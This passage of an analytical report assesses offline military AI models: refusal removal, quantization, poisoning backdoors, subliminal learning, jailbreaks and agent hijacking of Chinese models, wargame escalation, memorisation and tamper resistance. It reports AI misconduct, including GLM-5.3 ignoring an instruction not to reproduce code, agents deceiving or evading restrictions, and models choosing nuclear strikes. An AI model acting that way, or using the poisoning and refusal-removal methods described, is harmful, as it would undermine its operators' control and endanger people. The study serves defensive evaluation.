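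Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model's skill at the narrow task and its misbehaviour developed too closely together for a trainer to keep the skill and avoid the misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, Betley and colleagues cite work in which further training on a few good examples notably reduced misalignment.

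The main test behind these results has only eight questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and Betley and colleagues warn that it may not predict practical harm. Most of the datasets were also at least partly machine-written, so it is unclear how often human text has the same effect. This second limitation gives less reason to discount the results for EdgeRunner AI, because its training questions were machine-written too.

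### What rounding the weights does

Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even without further training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models with less compressed versions of those models. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers improved or stayed within two points of the less compressed version, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Someone who tested only the quality of ordinary answers would have approved all nine.

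The compression method mattered a great deal. Seven of the nine came from the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways of producing 4-bit files. None of the six copies in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for llama.cpp, lost refusals in this hidden way, and the largest change was under three points. One of the six still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. The study used English prompts, single questions and models of about 7 billion weights or fewer, and other language models labelled the answers.

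Kaya looked more closely at three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and registered the main tests in advance. In one test, each model had to continue a reply that had already begun to comply with a harmful request. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B turned 68 acceptable replies into harmful ones and 33 harmful replies into acceptable ones, out of 562:

change in harmful replies = (68 − 33) ÷ 562 = 6.2 percentage points

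Kaya also labelled the replies without knowing which copy had written each one, and these labels gave a larger estimate of 19.4 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33. In a second test, the models faced 400 requests that used tricks to get round refusals and could open their replies freely. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance is not clearly an improvement. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

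In Kadadekar's study, by contrast, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B fell by more than 20 percentage points. The two studies used different prompts and software, so neither result disproves the other. Both found little change with Q4_K_M.

To find out why the copies differed, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, but in a shuffled pattern. On average, the shuffled changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the shift in refusals. The effect therefore depends on the specific pattern of errors, and the number of bits is a poor guide to how refusals will change.

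Kaya also tried MXFP4, the format of the gpt-oss models. It had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-3B in the first test but cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16 points in the second. EdgeRunner AI rounds its retrained weights back to MXFP4, so it would need to measure refusals again after that step.

Other behaviours may degrade more than refusals. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised compliance with harmful requests but affected deception more strongly. The compressed models still followed clear, explicit instructions well but did worse on vague requests from real users. An acceptance test that uses only clear instructions would miss that loss, and a tired soldier is more likely to ask a vague question.

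A single answer is poor evidence of any of these changes. In Kaya's first test, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not shift significantly. If a model answers a question that it refused before an update, the update may still have had no general effect.

### How often models refuse soldiers

EdgeRunner AI published the results of its planned refusal tests in March 2026 in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The tests used 221 questions written by US Army veterans, mainly by one with 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans had to write questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe.

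The table shows some of the 31 public models and three military ones. The last column covers evasive replies, blank replies and replies stating that the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4% | 48.9% | 2.8% |
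| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5% | 64.6% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, not routine ones such as a mechanic's question about brakes, so soldiers would see lower refusal rates in a normal day's work. Even so, a model that declines 97 percent of the veterans' questions is a poor assistant for soldiers who need to ask them.

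EdgeRunner AI's training on 1.6 million military records lowered the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question in 221. This is surprising given the experiments with mathematics data. The low learning rate and large batches may have preserved the refusals, or OpenAI's safety training may be harder to undo than that of older models. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test either explanation.

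The choice of base model made far more difference. Gemma 3 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits, answered 48.4 percent of the questions without any military training. EdgeRunner Medium, based on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7 percent, but the study doesn't show how much the training contributed because it has no figure for the original Mistral model.

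Most of Claude's "other" replies were blank, and FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to filters the host runs around the model. A host can remove these filters for a military customer without changing the weights, whereas gpt-oss-20b's refusals are built into the weights that users download.

The way EdgeRunner AI counts refusals could make the answer rates too high. Its software searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sends only the replies that contain one to a judge model, which classifies them as refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance. A refusal worded differently would count as an answer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* warns that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models for this reason. Kadadekar found that compressed models tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways as their refusal rates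 fell.

FitzGerald and colleagues used the search because a judge alone often marked full answers as refusals. The violent content apparently triggered the judge's own safety training. Three different judges agreed on at least 98.6 percent of the replies they saw, but judges can make the same mistakes, and the team has not yet built a set of human labels to check them against.

### What fewer refusals cost

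Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its refusals. EdgeRunner AI did this to its 20B model to varying degrees, and FitzGerald and colleagues reported the side effects. The table shows six of the versions, with the last three columns giving the change in score relative to the unaltered EdgeRunner 20B.

| Veterans' questions answered | Non-military prompts refused | Military tests, average | General tests, average | TruthfulQA |
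|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +0.1% | +1.0% |
| 39.2% | 79% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −7.6% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

EdgeRunner AI presents the version with 69.5 percent as a stopgap. Its answer rate on the veterans' questions is 66.5 percentage points higher than the unaltered model's, and its scores on military tasks are an average of 2 percent lower. But the average hides a large drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Some of the small changes in the table could be due to chance, but the TruthfulQA drop grows steadily as refusals fall.

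At 93.1 percent, the losses reached 8 to 13 percent on three sets of combat-medic questions, 20 percent on vehicle maintenance and 28 percent on personnel matters. Pushing further lowered the military scores again, and the model also answered fewer of the veterans' questions. The team read the wrong answers by hand and found no major pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often, so the style of a reply would give a soldier no warning of an error.

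The second column, which deserves more attention than FitzGerald and colleagues give it, shows how often each version refused prompts from a separate set with no military content. The team used this set to represent harmful requests in general. The first version, which is almost the same as the unaltered model, refused 95 percent of them, which is some evidence that military training had left ordinary refusals in place. The stopgap version refused only 57 percent, so the team reduced refusals of lawful military questions partly by weakening refusals of harmful requests in general.

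That fits poorly with the company's stated aim. In their impact statement, FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing only the refusals that interfere with a mission and keeping other safety behaviour, such as protection of personal information. They also want altered models kept away from vulnerable people, such as children. In the long term, they propose building a military model whose later training excludes the data that causes unwanted refusals. They argue that this would also avoid the loss of ability, but they do not report having built such a model.

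A model built this way would need its own checks for emergent misalignment. According to a study that Betley and colleagues cite, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained only to be helpful became more misaligned after narrow training on bad data than the safety-trained versions did.

### Wargames with and without safety training

A planning model may do harm without anyone making a harmful request, because it chooses among actions on its own. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, using models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

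Four of the five models had gone through safety training, while GPT-4-Base had only been trained to predict text. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear actions made up 7.08 percent of its choices, compared with 0.21 percent for GPT-3.5, 0.20 percent for Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 or Claude 2. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 nuclear actions per simulation and GPT-3.5 about one.

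The gap is large, but safety training may explain only part of it. GPT-4-Base also had no training in following instructions, and Rivera and colleagues had to shorten its prompts by leaving out the list of past actions. They say GPT-4-Base does not represent the models people deploy.

GPT-4-Base is also a doubtful stand-in for a military model that refuses less often. Such a model keeps its instruction training, which GPT-4-Base lacks, and Betley and colleagues found that models trained to accept harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. A better test would run the same wargame with one model before and after removing its refusals.

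The safety-trained models are also a concern. Rivera and colleagues scored actions by severity, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.87 in the scenario without a conflict, slightly more than GPT-4-Base, because it took so many moderately hostile actions. All five models escalated at first, and none moved significantly towards peace over a whole simulation. GPT-3.5 justified one full nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's weapons. Its safety training had taught it to refuse harmful requests from a user, but evidently didn't stop it from choosing a harmful action when its role allowed one.

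Rivera and colleagues describe their experiment as an illustration, with simplified countries and limited checks on how the wording affected the results. The exact rates are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would behave. The design is still useful because a force could run the same experiment on a planning model before and after each update.

### What an answer rate leaves out

EdgeRunner AI makes a strong case against consumer refusals. War is violent, soldiers have to understand an enemy's methods to defend against them, and a refusal during combat can delay someone who has no time to spare. Most of the information is in manuals that the soldier is entitled to read. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that when a soldier asks a legitimate question, the model "must not refuse to answer".

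But a high answer rate is no evidence that a model respects the law of armed conflict, which among other things protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. All 221 of the veterans' questions are legitimate, so a model that would also help plan the killing of prisoners could get a perfect score. In October 2025, FitzGerald and colleagues wrote that their models must adhere to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own limits on when its soldiers may fire. Neither paper's main text reports a test of whether a model follows that law or those rules.

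The answer rate doesn't measure whether answers are correct, either. One of EdgeRunner AI's two machine-written test sets includes many invented terms and unanswerable questions, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, without identifying the carrier. The stopgap version answered 76 percent of this set, and none of its responses stated that it lacked the information. More than a tenth of some public models' responses did. A refusal may be safer for a soldier than a confident description of equipment that does not exist.

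Neither paper's main text reports a test for emergent misalignment or compares refusals before and after the final rounding to 4 bits. Neither covers refusals over a long conversation, how the altered model behaves as an agent, or what happens to refusals when a unit adds its own adapter. EdgeRunner AI may have tested some of these privately, since it keeps most of its military test sets secret.

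A test of respect for the law could use pairs of requests that differ in one decisive fact. For example, a model might receive two requests to plan a strike on the same building, with a note in one that the building is now a working hospital. The model should object to the request with the note and help with the other. Scoring both requests in each pair would identify models that refuse everything as well as models that refuse nothing. The law often depends on judgments about proportion and warning that a single fact can't settle, so military lawyers would have to write the pairs and agree on the answers.

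The test would also have to be fairly large. With 400 prompts, Kaya could measure the 10-point drop in Llama's compliance to within about 4 points either way. With 50 prompts, the margin would be about 11 points, so a battalion testing its own adapter could miss a 10-point change.

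## Poisoned training data, foreign base models and captured devices

A laptop with no connection is hard to attack from a distance, but nearly everything on it came from elsewhere. Another organisation trained the base model, the training text may include public web pages, and the adapter may come from a different unit. An opponent who tampers with any of these can influence the model before it goes offline, and one who captures the laptop can study the model at length.

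### Poisoned documents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

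Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, aiming for a model that wrote normally until a trigger appeared in its input and then produced gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

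A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny part of the largest training set:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times as large for the smallest model, yet the attack was no more effective. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them.

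Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a military contractor does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. But the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment and doesn't show how many examples would corrupt a model trained on manuals.

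The study has other limits. Its largest model was smaller than gpt-oss-20b. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and teaching an agent to sabotage one kind of task might take more examples. The researchers put the poisoned text straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get it collected and past any filters. Most importantly, they did not test whether a backdoor from the original training survives later safety training, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

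Even so, the result suggests that spot checks could easily miss poisoned data. If 250 of EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million training records were poisoned, that would be one in 6,400. Someone who read 1,000 records at random would have a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. To raise the chance to 95 percent, they would have to read about 19,000 records, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned record when they saw it.

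An attacker could get text into training data through websites or contractors. EdgeRunner AI took some of its data from websites, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. They add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an opponent could infiltrate, although researchers have done less work on how practical this is. The model that checks EdgeRunner's training records would probably remove a record containing a trigger followed by gibberish, but it would be less likely to remove one with a plausible wrong figure for a brake part, which could do damage without a trigger.

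An adapter from another unit is harder to inspect than a dataset because its recipients have only the weights. A digital signature can establish who issued the file, but not what its training data contained.

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A contractor shouldn't rely on clean training to remove a backdoor. EdgeRunner AI's low learning rate, which protects the base model's abilities, would probably also help to preserve a backdoor.

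### Traits in machine-written data

Training data can influence a model in ways that checking the text would not reveal. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated one such effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers. Although the numbers never mention cats, the student sometimes picks up the obsession, even opening its answers with "Purrfect!"

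Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Another group found it in a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma. The effect can therefore occur in models small enough to run on a laptop.

The risk arises when a model trains on data written by another model that has an unwanted trait. EdgeRunner AI trained a model on 1.6 million records written by another model, and nobody outside the company can judge whether the model that wrote them had such a trait. Machine-written summaries don't carry this risk if a model only looks them up and doesn't train on them.

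A pattern in a list of numbers that means nothing to a person presumably affects the student model because its weights respond to the pattern much as the teacher's do. If so, the risk could be narrower, and closely related models should be the most exposed. The EdgeRunner team tried such a pairing when it trained gpt-oss-20b on reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b.

The second detail is the training method, because the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, a unit that trains a small adapter on machine-written examples is at greater risk than a company that retrains the whole model. The results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't settle this because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

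An obsession with cats is also very different from a backdoor or a habit of giving bad medical advice, and the cat experiment doesn't show whether those would pass to a student model through questions about truck maintenance. The easiest precaution is to record which model wrote each batch of training data and to run the same behavioural tests on that model as on the student. If the unit later finds a fault in a model that wrote training data, it will at least know which of its other models to retest.

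### What evaluators have measured in Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, and some military developers outside China already build on them. The South Korean SALUTE team, for example, used Qwen. CAISI has tested several of the Chinese models.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the American evaluators put it about four months behind the leading US systems. Both findings concern the model's capabilities, so they would worry a force that has to defend against it more than one that wants to use it.

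Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's model in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. The result also matters less to a military user than it seems, since anyone who holds the weights can remove most refusals.

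The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. In another test without that rule, remembered code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A military unit that checked only whether the answers were correct would have rated the model highly and missed that it had not followed a direct instruction.

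*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment from July, focused on cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and is the most useful of the 2026 evaluations to a buyer. CAISI ran the model as an agent in a simulated office and hid hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not for as long as the closed American ones.

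Agent hijacking can work even against a model with no network connection. An enemy who expects soldiers to feed captured documents to an agent could plant instructions in those documents, without altering the training data or the weights.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' external filters and GLM-5.2 without any, to match how each would normally run. The gap therefore reflects differences in hosting as well as training.

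CAISI had earlier reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An intelligence analyst who uses such a model to read Chinese sources could get slanted answers that English-only testing would not reveal.

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results describe the model itself and not Z.ai's hosted service. But CAISI tested an 8-bit version on data-centre processors. The Chinese models that fit on a laptop are much smaller, went through different training and usually run at 4 bits, so a unit can't assume that Qwen3-8B resists hijacking because GLM-5.2 did.

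### Suspicions and American restrictions

None of these results is evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't describe any search for one. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but that is true of any model, including gpt-oss. The Chinese models differ from the others in who controls their developers, and a defence ministry can reasonably refuse a supplier for that reason when no test could clear it. The ministry should record the refusal as a judgment about the supplier, because a later tester who reads "security risk" may believe that somebody found a flaw in the model.

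The US Department of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security have each issued an order excluding DeepSeek under a federal supply chain security law, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The first two orders give no reasons. The third, for civilian agencies, cites known technical vulnerabilities, DeepSeek's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, and the intelligence value of the information that its apps and models collect.

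A copy of DeepSeek's weights on an air-gapped laptop sends nothing to China, so the last two reasons apply mainly to DeepSeek's online services, though the first could still apply offline. The military order may rest on classified evidence about the weights, or a rule with no exception for disconnected machines may be easier to enforce.

The House committees recommend going further and banning all Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. American forces would still have small models such as gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, but contractors would lose some of the strongest larger models.

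Any ban also depends on knowing where a model came from. The committees note that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on a base from Moonshot AI. Through distillation, a model with an American base can also be trained on text that a Chinese model wrote. Crowell & Moring report that the civilian order covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology, and that the agencies define the banned products differently. A contractor that sells to several agencies would benefit from listing every model a product derives from, including the ones that wrote its training data.

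### How far testing can find a backdoor

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned models generally kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar one. They also scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models trained without poisoned data, so they would have passed an acceptance test based on either measure.

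More questions don't help much either, because a trigger may be a phrase that no ordinary user would type. Searching blindly is hopeless. With gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is:

201,088³ ≈ 8,100,000,000,000,000

At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take more than 250,000 years.

An attacker who can't send text to the laptop has to choose a trigger that soldiers will enter themselves, such as a place name or vehicle type. Testers can therefore run the same questions with and without several thousand such words and look for sudden changes in the answers. This won't catch an attacker who can use a nonsense phrase as the trigger and deliver it in a planted document.

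A unit that holds the weights can look for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base on identical prompts, or by examining the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. But the comparison can reveal only what changed after the base was made. Souly and colleagues leave better methods of detecting backdoors to future work.

Testers have had more success finding faults that need no secret trigger. Irregular, for example, found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. In each case, testers found the behaviour by examining the agent's actions as well as its final answer. A good result on such tests suggests that common misbehaviour is less likely,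 but it provides very little evidence about whether a model contains a backdoor designed to stay hidden.

### What a captor learns

An enemy who seizes a working laptop gets the model, the adapter, the stored documents and any unencrypted logs. Losing the adapter and the documents does the most harm, because the base model may be one that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-20b.

A fine-tuned model can contain parts of its training text, because training raises the probability of exactly those tokens. The chance that it writes out a passage word for word when given the opening is the product of its probabilities for each token:

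chance of reproducing a passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a memorized 50-token passage about once in 200 tries. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the success rate to about 60 percent.

GLM-5.3 repeats code word for word, which is evidence that a leading model can memorise long passages. This is weaker evidence about military adapters, because GLM-5.3 is far larger and learned the code in its developer's own training. How much a fine-tuned model leaks should depend on how often each passage appeared during training. A sentence that appears once among 1.6 million records is probably fairly safe, but the risk is greater when a unit trains a model overnight on a few hundred messages and repeats them many times.

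A captor can learn doctrine from the model without recovering exact wording. If it answers soldiers' questions from its weights, it will answer his just as well, and he can ask as many as he likes.

Units have three main ways to limit the damage.

| Measure | Laptop captured switched off | Laptop captured while running | Needs a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Strong protection if the captor lacks the key | Little protection | No |
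| Remote wiping | Works only if the captor turns it on and it connects | Works if the order arrives in time | Yes |
| Deletable document store | Protects only what the unit has already deleted | Protects only what the unit has already deleted | No |

Encryption is the most useful of these protections for a disconnected unit. It scrambles everything on the disk, including the adapter, but the key stays in the laptop's memory while the model runs, so someone who captures the laptop while it is on may be able to recover it. A soldier who is about to be overrun should switch the laptop off, and an automatic shutdown on a short timer helps if he can't. Encryption gives little protection if he carries the password on a card in the same bag as the laptop.

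Remote wiping requires a communications link, and the unit uses a local model because it lacks a reliable one. A captor can also block the wipe signal by putting the laptop in a metal box. The unit could instead set the laptop to destroy its own encryption key after several days without contact with headquarters, but an enemy could then disable the tool by jamming the radio for that long.

If secret material stays in a document store that the model searches, the unit can quickly delete one report and leave everything else in place. It also has to delete the search index, because a program like Brazil's MATE keeps the text in small pieces, and clear any logs and saved conversations that quote the report. Overwriting a file on a modern drive may leave copies behind, so it is safer to encrypt each document with its own key and destroy the key when the document has to be deleted.

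Nobody can reliably remove a single report from trained weights in the same way. The unit would have to go back to a version from before the training and retrain without that report. It can delete a whole adapter quickly, but this also removes everything else the adapter learned.

It makes sense to train on material the force could tolerate losing, such as report formats and published doctrine, and to leave names, frequencies and current plans in the document store. The model will then depend on search to find those facts, and it will answer more slowly because it has to read the retrieved pages first.

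The difference also matters after a laptop is lost. If headquarters has a list of the documents on it, staff can change the frequencies and move the people named in them. There is no such list of what an adapter retains from its training data, so staff would have to assume that the enemy can recover anything in that data.

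## Safeguards that stay with the weights or the hardware

If a unit loses its communications link or an enemy captures its laptop, the only safeguards that still work are those already built into the model's weights or the laptop. A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text, train the model to resist alteration, or withhold a model that scores too high on tests of dangerous capabilities. The force that issues the laptop can control which model runs on it, for how long, and what the model can access.

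### Leaving the knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model to withhold things it knows. Filtering the original training text tries to stop the model from learning them, so later fine-tuning has less to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92 percent of the documents had none and went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove the dangerous ones, but for the strictest version the researchers removed every document the search had flagged. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on unrelated subjects as the one trained on unfiltered data.

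The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Filtering therefore suits a unit that wants to train its own adapter, because the protection should survive ordinary training.

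Ten thousand steps is still a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used fewer tokens than 50 batches of EdgeRunner AI's preferred size. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good training text harder to get than computing power. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

A later test gave a less favourable result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained the strictly filtered model at several learning rates. At the highest rate, it passed 60 percent on a biology test after about 126 steps, but at a lower rate it was still below 50 percent after 510 steps. Some of the recovery may be better guessing, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard version of that test. They had removed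 the questions that models could guess from the version they used. Even so, a figure such as "10,000 steps" applies only to the attack that produced it.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of the release, compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, whose biology text had not been cut this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

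More precise filters may work better. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, but the largest model had 1.8 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as gpt-oss-20b.

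A filter aimed at chemical weapons might also remove some of what a combat medic needs to know about how nerve agents work. The medic's unit could not fix this or add a filter of its own, because filtering has to happen during the original training, which few armed forces could afford to repeat.

Retrieval partly solves the medic's problem but also weakens the protection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no defence held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. On a field laptop, a medic can look up the approved manual, and so can a captor who gets into the document store. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without a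 model. The model's help would matter more if an agent combined many passages into a plan.

Filtering also seems to work on facts but not on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to produce abuse or go along with harmful requests does not. If so, a developer could filter out instructions for growing a pathogen but could not use filtering to make a model object to killing prisoners.

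### Training a model to resist alteration

Other developers have tried to make the finished weights hard to retrain. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy for several steps as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard held. It then adjusts the original so that the next attack will do worse. In simplified form, it minimises:

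loss = a × (safeguard failure after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Without the second term, the program could make the model resistant by making it useless. Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Outside tests soon cast doubt on this. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that changing the random seed, training program or dataset could overturn the original conclusions about TAR and a similar method. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that, before any attack, the published TAR model scored about 18 percent on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, against about 45 percent for the same Llama model without TAR. About 8 points of this 27-point gap came from answers in the wrong format. Under the worst attack, the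 harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower with TAR, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering attack, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025. Some are meant to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it useless if it does. The team tested six of the defences separately on four models. They trained each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples and measuring harm along the way. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37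 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and some of the other attacked models became harmful only by losing general ability. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the weights and then decide how long to train.

These methods may be more useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2 percent of the examples were harmful, roughly what a careless unit might do. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it barely helped against the full attack. A defence that makes the model useless could also be triggered by mistake, since a unit's demolition manual may look much like harmful data during training.

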